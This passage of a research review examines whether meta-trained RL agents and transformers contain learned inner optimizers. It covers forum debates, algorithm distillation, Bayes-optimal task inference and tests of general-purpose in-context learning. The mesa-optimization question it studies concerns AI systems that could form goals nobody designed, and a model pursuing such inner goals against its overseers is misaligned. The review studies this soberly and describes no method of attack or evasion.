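Demski had also asked why people saw an inner optimizer in these agents but not in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which also improves at a task when its prompt contains examples. Demski saw no reason why an inner learner should be more of an agent in these systems than in GPT-3, even though reinforcement learning sounds more like pursuing a goal than text prediction does. GPT-3's lack of recurrent memory did not seem to matter much either, since the model can reconstruct what it needs from the text at every step.

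Algorithm distillation combined the two cases in 2022, with a transformer that trained by prediction and then improved by trial and error. Some readers understandably took this as a proof of concept for learned optimizers. Earlier results had left people guessing what the inner algorithm might be, but here the training data came from known reinforcement learning algorithms.

This result is weaker evidence for Botvinick's claim than RL², though. The learning process didn't emerge on its own, because the researchers deliberately filled the data with examples of learning. The result does show that a transformer can acquire a learning process from examples, which matters if other training data, such as human writing, also contain records of people learning.

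Whether the transformer is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it produces its actions. In the grid worlds and the water maze, the source algorithms improved by gradient descent, which Hubinger and colleagues count as an optimizer. If the transformer ran such an algorithm in its forward pass, it would meet even their strict definition. But it could predict the recorded actions just as well by only continuing a learning curve familiar from training.

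## The case that they only condition on what they observe

People who doubt that these agents contain learned optimizers mostly accept the experimental results, but they object that a network would behave this way whether or not it contained one.

### A result that theory predicts

Rohin Shah made this argument in August 2020, in reply to Scholl's post. The best policy for a bandit must depend on past pulls and rewards, and reinforcement learning tends to find policies close to the best one. From these two facts, one could have predicted a network that tries both arms and then settles on the better one. Like Mikulik, Shah compared this network to one that watches the ball in Pong. He thought the bandit result sounded remarkable only because researchers have long studied bandits and call the methods for playing them "learning algorithms".

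At the time, the post was the most upvoted ever on the AI Alignment Forum. Shah thought this reflected badly on the forum, because readers had treated an obvious consequence of theory as important evidence.

The point is easier to see in terms of odds. Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the network searches internally for rewarding actions, and let $E$ be its improvement with frozen weights. Then

$$
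\frac{P(S\mid E)}{P(\neg S\mid E)}=\frac{P(E\mid S)}{P(E\mid \neg S)}\times\frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}
$$

If successful training would produce the improvement either way, the first fraction on the right is close to 1, and the odds barely change.

The weaker premise is that training finds near-optimal policies. In the 2016 version of the Harlow task, Wang and colleagues trained networks from many random starting points, using the best settings they had found. Only 43% of the networks with two stacked recurrent layers reached top performance, and only 26% of those with one layer did. A success therefore gave some information about how well training works, but not about what kind of algorithm it produces.

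People who didn't know the theory could also reasonably learn something from the result. The reader who had called inner learning crazy later described the result as evidence for people who hadn't understood the theory well enough to predict it.

Shah's first comment, made after skimming the 2018 paper, went too far in doubting that the network's activations were learning anything. When Scholl pressed him, he agreed that they were, on his understanding of the word. He also accepted that "conditioning on observations" and "giving rise to a separate learning algorithm" were both reasonable descriptions of the network. The remaining dispute is whether the second description adds anything to the first.

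### What "mesa-optimization" would have to mean

Shah also said he didn't understand what people meant by the likelihood of mesa-optimization, and he considered two possible meanings.

If they mean that a network's weights might encode a search algorithm, Shah thought the bandit result was almost no evidence of this, because good behaviour on the training tasks doesn't show how the network produces it.

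People who ask how likely mesa-optimization is might instead mean the chance that a trained policy learns without gradient descent. Shah couldn't imagine a generally intelligent system trained by deep reinforcement learning for which this wasn't true. When people call such a system intelligent, they mean that its policy is intelligent, and an intelligent policy has to learn quickly while it runs. Under this definition, every such system would be a mesa-optimizer, so we would learn nothing new about its dangers by finding that it is one.

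Hubinger agreed with much of this. He said he had already told Adam Shimi, another forum member, that nothing in the post was new and that it wasn't really evidence about mesa-optimization, because it wasn't evidence about the internal structure of models. He had upvoted it anyway. He also thought Shah's point was the same as his own argument from timing. Shah didn't at first understand what Hubinger meant by "requires learning", but came to agree.

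The dilemma leaves out the possibility that inner learning comes in degrees, which is how Demski answered it. A network could learn more widely than a Pong player without running a search, and how widely it learns could matter for safety.

### Staying with the winner

Nevan Wichers's rule for the Harlow task usually repeats the most rewarding recent choice but occasionally chooses at random, so it would pick the wrong image about 5% of the time. The successful network in the 2016 paper always chose the rewarded image from the second trial on, so it can't be following that rule exactly. But the rule is easy to fix, since an agent that repeats its choice after a success and switches after a failure plays the Harlow task perfectly.

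Noisy bandits are a harder test. On the two-armed bandit with independent payoffs, an agent that stays with an arm after a success and switches after a failure earns about 59 points in 100 pulls. That is roughly halfway between what it would earn with no memory and what it would earn if it knew the better arm from the start. Thompson sampling earns much more, and the network that Wang and colleagues trained had less regret than Thompson sampling, so it must have kept track of more than its last result.

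Gwern Branwen answered Wichers by citing papers on ideal Bayesian play, and added that a single neuron would be enough to track the winning arm. Branwen also quoted Michael Duff, who in 2002 described computing a policy for such play as compiling a learning strategy in advance and then loading it into an agent.

This is a good answer to Wichers, but it doesn't hurt Shah, whose argument already assumes that training gets close to the best policy.

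Wichers made another point that the reply doesn't refute. Any agent that can't see its whole situation has to act partly to get information, and in these experiments that information happens to be about a reward.

### Scholl's reply

Scholl asked why the researchers had been surprised by the result if it was so predictable. Shah had suggested that they might not be very familiar with AI. Scholl found this implausible, because a few of them had computer science degrees and all but one had co-authored earlier papers on machine learning. The RL² paper, whose authors clearly knew the field, also described its network as able to learn in its hidden activations.

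The 2016 DeepMind paper shows little sign of the surprise. Wang and colleagues cite work on learning with fixed weights going back to 1990. They say their method extends to reinforcement learning a technique that Hochreiter and colleagues used in 2001 for supervised learning, where the network sees the correct answers. Botvinick's group may well have been surprised before they knew this literature, but by the time they published they could explain why the effect should occur.

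Scholl's other evidence was about what the network computes, including the two-step task, where the network's choices looked model-based, and a network that solved mazes. Scholl credited these experiments to OpenAI, but they appear in DeepMind's 2016 paper, so they don't provide an independent judgement from a second group.

Shah's objection to inferring search from behaviour applies to the two-step task. In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) had already used simulations to show that model-free strategies can produce behaviour that looks model-based under certain conditions. Wang and colleagues cited that work when they said they suspected their own network was using such a strategy.

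Later evidence also favours the suspicion. Li and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and fitted several families of model to their choices. Two families fitted best overall, one in which the agent plans using knowledge of where actions lead and one in which it infers a hidden state of the task and responds to that. In a trial-by-trial comparison, only the hidden-state model matched the networks' choice probabilities. More training made this match closer rather than turning the networks into planners.

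In the maze experiment, the layout never changed, but the goal moved among four alcoves from one episode to the next. A trained agent took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory showed no such improvement. The trained network's estimate of future reward also rose well before the goal came into view, so it evidently remembered where the goal was.

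Another DeepMind group had already published this experiment as work on navigation, without claiming that a second learning algorithm had emerged. Wang and colleagues called the same results a clear demonstration of meta-reinforcement learning. Only the description of the network had changed, which is close to Shah's complaint. Remembering which of four alcoves holds the goal would be enough to produce the result.

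### Locating a task and learning one

The forum commenter Vaniver proposed making the disagreement more precise by distinguishing between locating a task and learning one. A network locates a task when it works out which task it faces, among those it can already do. It learns a task when it acquires an ability that outer training did not supply.

The linked bandits show how much an agent can do by locating its task. Suppose one arm gives a reward with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.75, and the agent doesn't know which is which. A reward on the left arm triples the odds that the left arm is better, and so does a failure on the right arm. The other two outcomes cut those odds to a third. The agent therefore needs to track only one number, $k$, which goes up by one for each result that favours the left arm and down by one for each result that favours the right. The odds that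 the left arm is better are $3^k$ to 1.

Both arms are equally informative here, so there's no reason to explore. The best policy is to pull left when $k$ is positive and right when it is negative.

The same policy is also best for the easier and harder versions, and for the version in which one arm's payoff probability can be anything from 0 to 1. The gap between the arms affects how confident the agent should be, but not which arm it should pull. A network that had learned to keep this one count would therefore transfer perfectly between these versions, though Wang and colleagues took such transfer as evidence that the inner learner generalizes somewhat beyond its training.

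Demski accepted this kind of distinction but, as the weather example suggests, did not think it was sharp. He expected systems to keep moving towards learning.

Shah found this reasonable and had trouble seeing how anyone could expect otherwise. His criticism was therefore compatible with concern about future systems, but he objected to treating bandit results as a reason for that concern.

### Eighty-one goals in a dark room

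Algorithm distillation looked like a better candidate for real inner learning because its training data recorded reinforcement learning algorithms at work. In *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper* (2022), Sam Marks wrote that DeepMind's paper shocked him at first because it seemed to be strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer, but he changed his mind after looking closely at the tasks.

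Tasks in Dark Room differ only in the position of the invisible goal, so a 9-by-9 room has 81 tasks. Once the context includes a trial that reached the goal, it shows where the goal is. Marks suspected that the transformer had learned little more than to return to where it was rewarded, and to wander if it hadn't yet been rewarded. The farthest corner is eight steps from the starting point, so an agent that follows this rule can spend more than half of every later 20-step trial on the goal. It needs no general method for planning or for weighing exploration against exploitation.

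Marks stated the rule in terms of where a rewarded trial ended. This works if the agent stays on the goal, as it should in the ordinary version, which rewards every step there. The harder version gives the reward only once, and the agent may then leave, so the network has to find the step on which the reward appeared. That is still easy, because the context lists the agent's coordinates at every step.

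The 6,561 combinations in Dark Key-to-Door are less of a problem for Marks than they seem. Each combination pairs one of 81 key positions with one of 81 door positions. With nearly 2,000 randomly chosen combinations in training, each key position and each door position would have come up about 25 times. The test tasks were new pairs of familiar positions, so an agent could solve them by remembering two positions instead of one.

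The rule of returning to a rewarded position doesn't fully explain the transformer's behaviour. When Laskin and colleagues gave the transformer part of another agent's learning history to start from, it improved sooner if the behaviour in that history was better. An agent that only followed the rule would need just one success, however clumsy the rest of the trial was. To account for this, Marks supposed that the network also acts less competently when its context looks like a beginner's work. This explanation is close to the sceptical reading, in which the network identifies a stage of a familiar learning curve and continues from there.

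Individual runs could help test this. A network that followed the simple rule would jump from wandering to near-perfect play after its first success. The average of many such runs would still rise smoothly, because the first success would come at different times in different runs. Laskin and colleagues' main published curves average 100 runs, 20 for each of five trained networks, so gradual improvement in them doesn't show that any one agent improved gradually.

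Their bandit experiment is the best evidence against a narrow reading, since the transformer still did well when the better arms were mostly even-numbered instead of odd. But even-numbered arms had been better in about 5% of training, so the transformer had already seen a few tasks like these. A rule that treats all arms alike would also transfer, even if it was useless outside bandits.

#### Why expert data failed

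Marks has to explain why expert distillation failed, because those networks also had several trials in their contexts and could have learned to return to a rewarded place. He argued that an expert succeeds on every trial, so reward in the training data was uninformative and the networks had no chance to learn to respond differently after a failure. He guessed that such a network picks a goal position familiar from training and keeps going there, even when it gets no reward.

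Marks agrees with Laskin and colleagues that such a network fails to explore, but disagrees about what the successful network does. He thinks that when it explores, it is probably imitating an incompetent beginner, which happens to be useful when the goal is unknown.

#### The questions about Watermaze

A commenter asked whether the argument could apply to Watermaze, where the hidden platform can be anywhere in a continuous space, so the network can't have trained on every possible goal. The agent always began at the centre, though the commenter believed it started from random positions, which would have made the task harder.

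Marks again explained the behavior as the agent returning to where the previous successful trial ended. He estimated from the published curves that the context covered only one or two trials of 50 steps. He concluded that earlier steps drop out of the context as the agent goes through the thousands of steps on the graphs, and that a successful agent is working from its memory of one or two good trials.

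Watermaze is still harder for the network than Dark Room, because the agent has no coordinates to copy and has to find its way using the coloured patterns on the walls. The fixed starting point helps, because the agent could partly repeat the movements that worked last time. The result shows that the network can use visual memory in new cases, but not that it could learn a different kind of task.

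The commenter also wondered why a network trained to predict whole learning histories improved faster than its source algorithms, when it should have imitated their long incompetent stretches too. The commenter suggested that copying a good trial might be such an easy habit that it distorts the imitation. Part of the explanation is that the source algorithms learned from pooled experience, so each recorded history showed rapid improvement.

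Another reader, whose position was much like Shah's, argued that predictive models can imitate many kinds of agents, so it would not be surprising if one could imitate a crude reinforcement learner. Even a transformer that had learned a good reinforcement learning algorithm would not have changed this reader's mind much.

#### What would change Marks's mind

Marks said that if a transformer trained on Dark Room tasks could learn from its context to collect keys and unlock boxes, he would take this as strong evidence of a mesa-optimizer with a fairly general reinforcement learning algorithm. Dark Key-to-Door doesn't meet this standard, because the network that solved it had trained on the same kind of task.

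Transfer to other environments is a good test of generality but a poor test of optimization as Hubinger and colleagues define it. A network that searches for rewarding actions in Dark Room but is useless anywhere else would fail the test and still be a mesa-optimizer. A network could also pass by using a broadly useful learning rule that involves no search.

### Where the two views part

The two views give different answers to five questions.

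| Question | If training has produced an inner optimizer | If the network only conditions on what it observes |
|---|---|---|
| How general is the inner learning? | More varied training pushes it towards methods that work on unfamiliar tasks | It identifies which member of a familiar family it faces |
| What does the network compute? | A reinforcement learning algorithm, possibly with planning | A summary of its history and a trained response to that summary |
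| What role does reward play? | The inner learner pursues it, or something that went with it in training | It is one more observation about the task |
| How much can the inner learner do? | It could become a powerful learner in its own right | It fills in details that outer training left open |
| Do these agents support the worry about misaligned goals? | They show that ordinary training can produce learners nobody designed | They would behave the same way without any inner goal, so the worry needs other evidence |

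## Inference over familiar tasks or general-purpose learning?

For simple tasks, we can calculate what a perfectly meta-trained agent would do. It would use Bayes' rule to infer which of its training tasks it faces, and act accordingly. Researchers can compare trained networks with this ideal agent, then test the networks on tasks where the ideal agent would fail.

### Why meta-training should produce Bayesian inference

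*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) begins with a network that only makes predictions. Suppose it trains on sequences of coin tosses. Half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75, and half from a coin with probability 0.25. The network never sees which coin produced a sequence. Its training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each outcome, and it minimizes this loss by matching the frequencies in the data.

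If the first coin lands heads 75% of the time and the second 25%, then out of 800 sequences from each, about 600 from the first and 200 from the second start with heads. About three-quarters of the sequences that start with heads therefore come from the first coin, and the next toss is heads in 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 62.5% of them. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The network doesn't need to be taught Bayes' rule, because the coin that favours heads is already overrepresented among the sequences that start with heads.

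In general, the prediction that minimizes the loss is

$$
\pi^*(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_{M}P(M\mid x_{<t})\,P(x_t\mid M,x_{<t})
$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the history so far, $x_t$ is the next outcome and $M$ is a task. Each task's prediction counts in proportion to how probable the history makes that task. Ortega and colleagues call this amortized Bayesian inference, because training pays the cost of the calculation in advance. Afterwards the network goes straight from a history to an answer.

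The argument also applies to choosing actions. The objective $J(\theta)$ from the background section averages reward over the training tasks, and the policy that maximizes it is by definition Bayes-optimal for them. Such a policy is harder to learn than a good predictor, because the agent's data depend on its own actions. Ortega and colleagues also describe an easier method that trains a network to predict an expert's actions. This produces a Thompson sampler, as in the theorem about decision-pretrained transformers.

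All this assumes that the network can represent the ideal solution, that training finds it, and that the memory starts every episode in the same state. Ortega and colleagues call the second assumption very strong, and it can fail, as it did for the many networks that never mastered the Harlow task.

This kind of inner learning can arise without a purpose-built set of tasks. A network with limited memory that trains on one long stream of data must keep returning to some memory state, and the stretches between returns serve as separate tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that designers can't easily control what such a network learns to learn, and connect this to open problems in AI safety.

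### A bandit worked by hand

In the two-armed bandit from the background section, each arm's payoff probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A player can represent its beliefs about an arm with a Beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all values as equally likely. The player adds 1 to α after each reward from that arm and 1 to β after each failure. Its estimate of the arm's payoff probability is α/(α + β).

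| Pull and result | Belief about left | Estimate | Belief about right | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 1. Left pays | Beta(2, 1) | 2/3 | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 2. Left fails | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 | Beta(1, 1) | 1/2 |
| 3. Right fails | Beta(2, 2) | 1/2 | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 |
| 4. Left pays | Beta(3, 2) | 3/5 | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 |
| 5. Left pays | Beta(4, 2) | 2/3 | Beta(1, 2) | 1/3 |

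An arm with payoff probability $p$ produces a given series of $s$ rewards and $f$ failures with probability $p^s(1-p)^f$, whatever their order, so the four counts are a sufficient statistic.

The estimates alone don't determine the best pull. After the second pull both are 1/2. Suppose only two pulls remain. If the player pulls left and then chooses whichever arm looks better, it earns on average

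$$
\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac35+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12=1.05
$$

If it starts with the right arm instead, it earns

$$
\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\approx1.08
$$

The right arm is the better choice because the player knows less about it, so a reward there would raise its estimate further.

This player explores, responds to rewards and tends to do better as the episode goes on, so to an observer it is clearly learning. But it works out only which of the familiar payoff probabilities each arm has, and its starting beliefs and its rule for updating them never change.

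### The ideal player depends on its training tasks

An ideal player for a narrower set of tasks would learn much less. Suppose its training bandits always had one arm that paid with probability 0.25 and another with probability 0.75. We then give it a bandit whose arms pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.9. If it starts with the 0.75 arm, its rewards match what it expects from the better arm, so it will usually stay there and never discover that the other arm pays more.

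The player in the table would have no trouble with this bandit, but it would struggle with one whose left arm pays on every odd-numbered pull and whose right arm pays on every even-numbered one. Anyone who noticed the pattern could collect a reward every time. The player can't notice it because its four counts don't record the order of the results, so whichever arm it settles on pays only half the time.

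Ortega and colleagues mention a much wider family that includes every sequence a computer program can generate, with shorter programs more probable. An ideal predictor for this family would eventually learn any computable pattern, including the alternating arms. It would be a general-purpose learner, even though it would still only be inferring which of its training tasks it faced.

Task inference and general-purpose learning can therefore be the same mechanism. The practical question is whether a network trained on a limited set of tasks can learn anything that the ideal player for that set could not.

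### Comparing trained networks with the ideal

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on 14 tasks with known solutions. Ten involved predicting random outcomes, such as coin tosses, and four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the team trained ten recurrent networks on each task.

The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the ideal players. Networks with different starting weights also converged on the same behaviour during training. For the prediction tasks, the team compared the probabilities the network and the ideal player gave to each outcome. For the bandits, it compared only the rewards they earned, because different policies can be equally good. The bandit comparison therefore could not detect differences in choices that left the reward unchanged.

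Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings of the trained network and the ideal player using the idea of simulation from theoretical computer science. One machine simulates another if a consistent translation maps the second machine's states to states of the first, so that the two stay in matching states and give the same outputs. The team trained a separate small network to translate the trained network's states into the ideal player's. From the translated states, the ideal player reproduced the trained network's outputs well.

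Translation in the other direction was less accurate. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks retain more information than they need. The ideal player is in the same state after heads, tails, heads as after tails, heads, heads, but a network may be in two different states, because nothing in training forces it to discard the order of the flips.

In the bandit tasks, the states of untrained networks were often about as easy to translate as those of trained ones. A large recurrent network with random weights tends to end up in a different state after each history, so a translator can recover the counts from that state. Finding the counts in a network's memory therefore doesn't prove that training put them there, and the match in outputs is better evidence. Studies that probe networks for such information have the same problem.

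*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) extends the comparison to data whose statistics change abruptly. The test tasks in the 2020 study came from the same distributions as the training tasks, so a network that could learn much more than the ideal player would have looked the same.

### Two tests of posterior sampling

Chen and colleagues set a stricter standard, using transformers trained on bandits. Their definition of a posterior sampler loosens the formula given earlier for a perfectly trained decision-pretrained transformer (DPT). It allows any starting beliefs and any fixed rule for choosing an arm in each task, not just choosing the best one. A network can meet the definition through its behaviour alone, without representing any beliefs internally.

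Every posterior sampler must meet two conditions. One is sufficient-statistic invariance:

$$
\pi(a\mid D)=\pi(a\mid D')\quad\text{whenever } S(D)=S(D')
$$

where $\pi(a\mid D)$ is the probability of choosing arm $a$ after history $D$, and $S$ is the sufficient statistic. Two histories that carry the same evidence must lead to the same choices. Chen and colleagues tested this by altering histories without changing how often each arm had been pulled or its total reward. They either sorted the pulls from the lowest reward to the highest or replaced each arm's rewards with other numbers that had the same average.

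The other condition is the martingale property:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[\pi(a\mid D_{n+m})\mid D_n\right]=\pi(a\mid D_n)
$$

Here $D_n$ is a history of $n$ pulls, and the network itself imagines the next $m$ pulls and their rewards. The condition means that a Bayesian can't expect to change its mind in a particular direction. After the five pulls in the table above, for example, a Thompson sampler tries the right arm with probability 1/7. Suppose it now pulls left. It expects a reward with probability 2/3, which would lower the 1/7 to 3/28, and a failure with probability 1/3, which would raise it to 3/14. The average of the two is

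$$
\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac{3}{28}+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac{3}{14}=\tfrac17
$$

The second test requires reward predictions, which an ordinary DPT doesn't make, so Chen and colleagues added two variants. DPT′ predicts the best arm and its reward. GDPT learns from records of Thompson sampling and predicts the next pull and its reward.

All three kinds of network failed every invariance test, each of which used 5,000 newly sampled bandits. In the martingale tests, which used 5,000 imagined continuations of one history, DPT′ always failed and GDPT passed only twice. Yet on bandits with normally distributed payoffs, GDPT's regret tracked that of Thompson sampling closely, and more closely than ordinary DPT's did.

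Chen and colleagues rebuilt DPT and DPT′ so that the order of the pulls could not affect them. The rebuilt versions handled sorted histories perfectly but still failed when the rewards were different, and the rebuilt DPT′ still failed the martingale tests, so sensitivity to order was not the main cause of the failures.

### How large the deviations are

Many of the p-values are below $10^{-100}$, and some are below $10^{-300}$. They measure how confident we can be that the average change is not exactly zero, which is a different matter from how big it is. The test statistic is

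$$
T^2=N\,\bar Z^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\bar Z
$$

where $N$ is the number of bandits, $\bar Z$ is the average change in the arm probabilities and $\Sigma$ describes how much those changes vary between bandits. Since $N$ multiplies everything else, a large sample makes even a slight change significant. With 5,000 bandits and five arms, an average shift of about 0.04 standard deviations is enough to fail.

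Calculated from the published p-values, DPT's average shifts in the invariance tests range from about 0.08 standard deviations, which is slight, to more than 0.5, which is moderate. These figures don't measure how much the choices changed. For example, if altering a history typically moves an arm's probability by two percentage points, half a standard deviation is only about one point.

The averaging also hides some kinds of error. In two of the three types of bandit, the five arms are interchangeable before play begins. A network that treated them alike would give each an average probability of one-fifth, with or without the alterations, so it would pass the test however badly it misread the evidence. The failures on these bandits therefore show that altered histories change how strongly the networks favour particular arms, such as the first or the third. This violates Bayes' rule, but it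 is a poor measure of how well the networks weigh evidence.

The altered histories are also unlike those in training. Sorting puts all the lowest rewards first, which almost never happens by chance in a long history. In the bandits with normally distributed payoffs, the replacement rewards vary nearly twice as much around their average as the real ones do. An ideal player would be unaffected, but a network that plays almost ideally on ordinary histories could still respond strangely to these.

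DPT′ was probably at a further disadvantage in the martingale tests because it learned to predict the reward of the best arm, which is usually higher than the reward of an arm chosen under uncertainty. Even after perfect training, the rewards it simulates would be too high, so we should expect its beliefs to drift. GDPT predicts the rewards that follow each pull, so its failures are more informative.

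Chen and colleagues have good evidence that these networks don't do exact posterior sampling. The networks may still come close to it on ordinary histories, as GDPT's regret suggests. The evidence also fits the earlier finding that recurrent networks can be in different states after histories with the same counts. None of this shows that the networks are general-purpose learners, since a network can do worse than the ideal player without being able to learn anything the ideal player can't.

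### When more tasks lead to broader learning

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) found networks that depart from the ideal player in a more useful way. They trained transformers on linear regression, where the network sees up to 16 examples of inputs $x$ and outputs $y$ and has to predict the next output. Each task has its own eight hidden weights, $w$, and an output is the weighted sum of the inputs plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$.

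Raventós and colleagues limited training to a fixed number of tasks and compared the network with two methods. The first is the ideal player for exactly those tasks. It averages their weights, counting each task according to how well it fits the examples so far:

$$
\hat w=\sum_i c_i\,w_i,\qquad c_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w_i^{\top}x_j\right)^2\right)
$$

The second is ridge regression, the ideal method when the weights could be any numbers drawn from a normal distribution:

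$$
\hat w=\left(X^{\top}X+\sigma^2 I\right)^{-1}X^{\top}y
$$

where $X$ and $y$ now collect all the examples so far. Ridge regression can learn tasks that never appeared in training.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the first method and did badly on new tasks. With more tasks, it moved towards ridge regression. Below a turning point between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, more examples of the same tasks made the network more like the optimal predictor for those tasks. Above it, more examples made the network more like ridge regression, even though this gave it a slightly higher loss on the training tasks.

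This is direct evidence that a network can learn more than the ideal player for its training tasks. But ridge regression is also Bayesian, with a broader prior. The network had generalized from a finite list of regression problems to all problems of the same form, and it didn't have to explore. Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more training tasks to reach the turning point, presumably because they can store more tasks individually. Making a network bigger without adding tasks could therefore make its inner learning narrower.

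In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) tested a larger difference between training and test tasks. They made many classification tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by scrambling the images with random projections and shuffling the labels. A transformer received a series of labelled images from one task and had to label the next image.

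As the number of training tasks grew, the network went through three phases. At first it memorized the tasks and gained nothing from the examples. Then it improved with examples, but only on training tasks. With at least 8,192 tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks, including some made from other image collections. Kirsch and colleagues call the second phase task identification and the third general-purpose learning.

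The table gives accuracy, in percent, after 99 examples. Both fixed-weight networks had trained only on tasks made from MNIST. Guessing would score about 10%.

| Images | Transformer, fixed weights | Recurrent network, fixed weights | Gradient descent after each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7 | 25.4 | 70.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 62.2 | 28.1 | 50.8 |
| KMNIST Japanese characters | 53.4 | 18.1 | 37.9 |
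| CIFAR-10 photographs | 19.4 | 12.1 | 14.8 |
| SVHN house numbers | 14.6 | 11.1 | 10.2 |

The network had trained only on digits, so its results on clothing and Japanese characters are impressive. But scrambling makes the collections more alike, because it turns every image into a list of numbers with no visible shapes. A rule that gives a new image the label of the most similar earlier ones would work on all the collections. This simple rule is a real learning method that works on much more than digits, so general-purpose learning doesn't have to be sophisticated.

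### Agents on unfamiliar tasks

Neither of these studies involved reinforcement learning, but Kirsch and others applied the same approach to agents in *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*. They trained transformers on recorded experience from reinforcement learning tasks and used random projections to add variety. The agents then learned by trial and error on robot control problems outside the training distribution. According to Moeini and colleagues, an agent trained to control a four-legged robot could learn to balance a pole on a moving cart.

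This is the best evidence so far in this section that an agent's inner learning can extend to a different kind of task. An ideal player that knew only the four-legged robot would have no reason to do well with the cart. But the random projections may greatly widen the range of training tasks, because they stop the agent from relying on what any particular input or action means. Kirsch and colleagues describe their agents as a first step.

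Moeini and colleagues suggest that many earlier agents did little more than match a new task to similar ones from training and act accordingly. They think newer agents run more advanced learning algorithms and therefore generalize better, but they list the reason for the improvement as an open problem.

Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, used reinforcement learning to fine-tune the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a game called Frozen Lake. The player crosses a grid with hidden holes and gets a reward only at the goal. Training used 250 versions of the game on maps three to five tiles wide and high. The order of attempts in the data was random, so the model could not learn to continue a recorded learning curve, as a transformer trained by algorithm distillation might.

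On new maps of the same size, the model at first reached the goal about 10% of the time and later did far better. On maps six or seven tiles wide and high, it improved but had limited success. These scores overstate the in-context learning, because the experimenters replaced many of the model's early actions with random ones and phased this out over 20 attempts. Performance could have risen simply because the model was choosing more of its own actions.

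Two other tests partly avoid this problem. In one, the map changed without warning after 30 attempts. The score dropped, then recovered even though the scheduled random actions had ended. In the other, the model saw a path to a hole and a crossing path to the goal. It had to combine parts of both, and it succeeded in all five trials.

The larger maps use the same game and rules, so they are a fairly mild test of generality. The model also explored poorly. It usually avoided the holes but often moved in loops without finding the goal, and it did badly without the forced random actions. A general-purpose learner would need to explore by itself.

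### An experiment that would separate the two views

A decisive test would extend Raventós and colleagues' experiment on regression to reinforcement learning. Researchers would train a network on a limited set of tasks and calculate how an optimal agent for that set would behave. They would then test the network on new tasks that this agent couldn't learn but a more general learner could.

Experimenters could use the earlier examples for this. A network trained only on arms that pay with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75 could be tested on arms that pay with probabilities 0.75 and 0.9. One trained on bandits with many different fixed payoffs could be tested on the arms that pay alternately. If the network's score stayed close to that of the ideal player for its training tasks, this would support the view that it only infers which familiar task it faces. If it began to score higher than that player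 during the episode, and lost the advantage when its memory was cleared, its inner learning would be more general than its training tasks required.

Researchers would have to specify the family of training tasks in advance, because otherwise they could explain any success as inference over a broader family. This is much harder outside simple tasks. Nobody can calculate how an ideal player would act across the billions of tasks on which DeepMind trained AdA, so AdA's success on held-out tasks is compatible with both inference over familiar tasks and general-purpose learning.

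## What algorithm runs inside the network?

Two networks can behave alike but run different algorithms, so some researchers have looked inside meta-trained agents to see which algorithm they run. The kind of evidence these researchers have limits what they can conclude.

In the noisy two-armed bandit, a good player needs something like four counts, one of rewards and one of failures for each arm. A construction is a set of hand-designed weights that would make a network keep those counts. It proves that the architecture can do this, but training may produce something else. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read the counts from the network's activations. If it works on new episodes, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Mikulik and colleagues could often recover such counts even from untrained networks. An intervention changes the stored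 information, for instance by adding three to the count of failures on the left arm. If the network then avoids that arm, it was using the information.

In very small networks, researchers can also compare the trained weights with a construction, number by number.

### Beliefs in recurrent agents

Alver and Precup proposed that the hidden state of an RL² agent holds a belief, meaning a probability for each task the agent might be in. To test this, they trained a second agent, RL¹, whose hidden state they cleared after every trial, so it could not run a learning algorithm across trials. From the second trial on, they told RL¹ which task it was in.

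On the bandit in which one arm always gives a reward, RL¹ learned much like RL² and ended with the same strategy and the same average of 9.5. In a corridor with a goal at either the left or the right end, both agents searched for the goal in the first trial and walked straight to it in the second.

Knowing the task is therefore enough to explain what RL² does after the first trial. But Alver and Precup did not read or alter the network's hidden state, so they showed only that a belief about the task would be sufficient. Each environment had two tasks, and a single informative result revealed which one the agent was in, so a belief about the task, a memory of the last rewarded action and a more general learning algorithm would all produce the same behaviour.

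Alver and Precup also used their view to explain some failures of RL². In one earlier experiment, an agent trained to make a simulated ant walk forwards could not make it walk backwards. We would expect this failure if the agent only identifies tasks from training, but an agent with a narrow learning algorithm could fail in the same way.

Kuo, Dabney and colleagues examined the hidden states directly in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025). They used tasks for which they could calculate the ideal beliefs. In the Tiger task, the agent chooses between two doors. It loses 100 points if it opens the door hiding a tiger and gains 10 if it opens the one hiding a treasure. Before choosing, it can give up a point to listen for an unreliable clue. In a harder version, the tiger can move between the doors.

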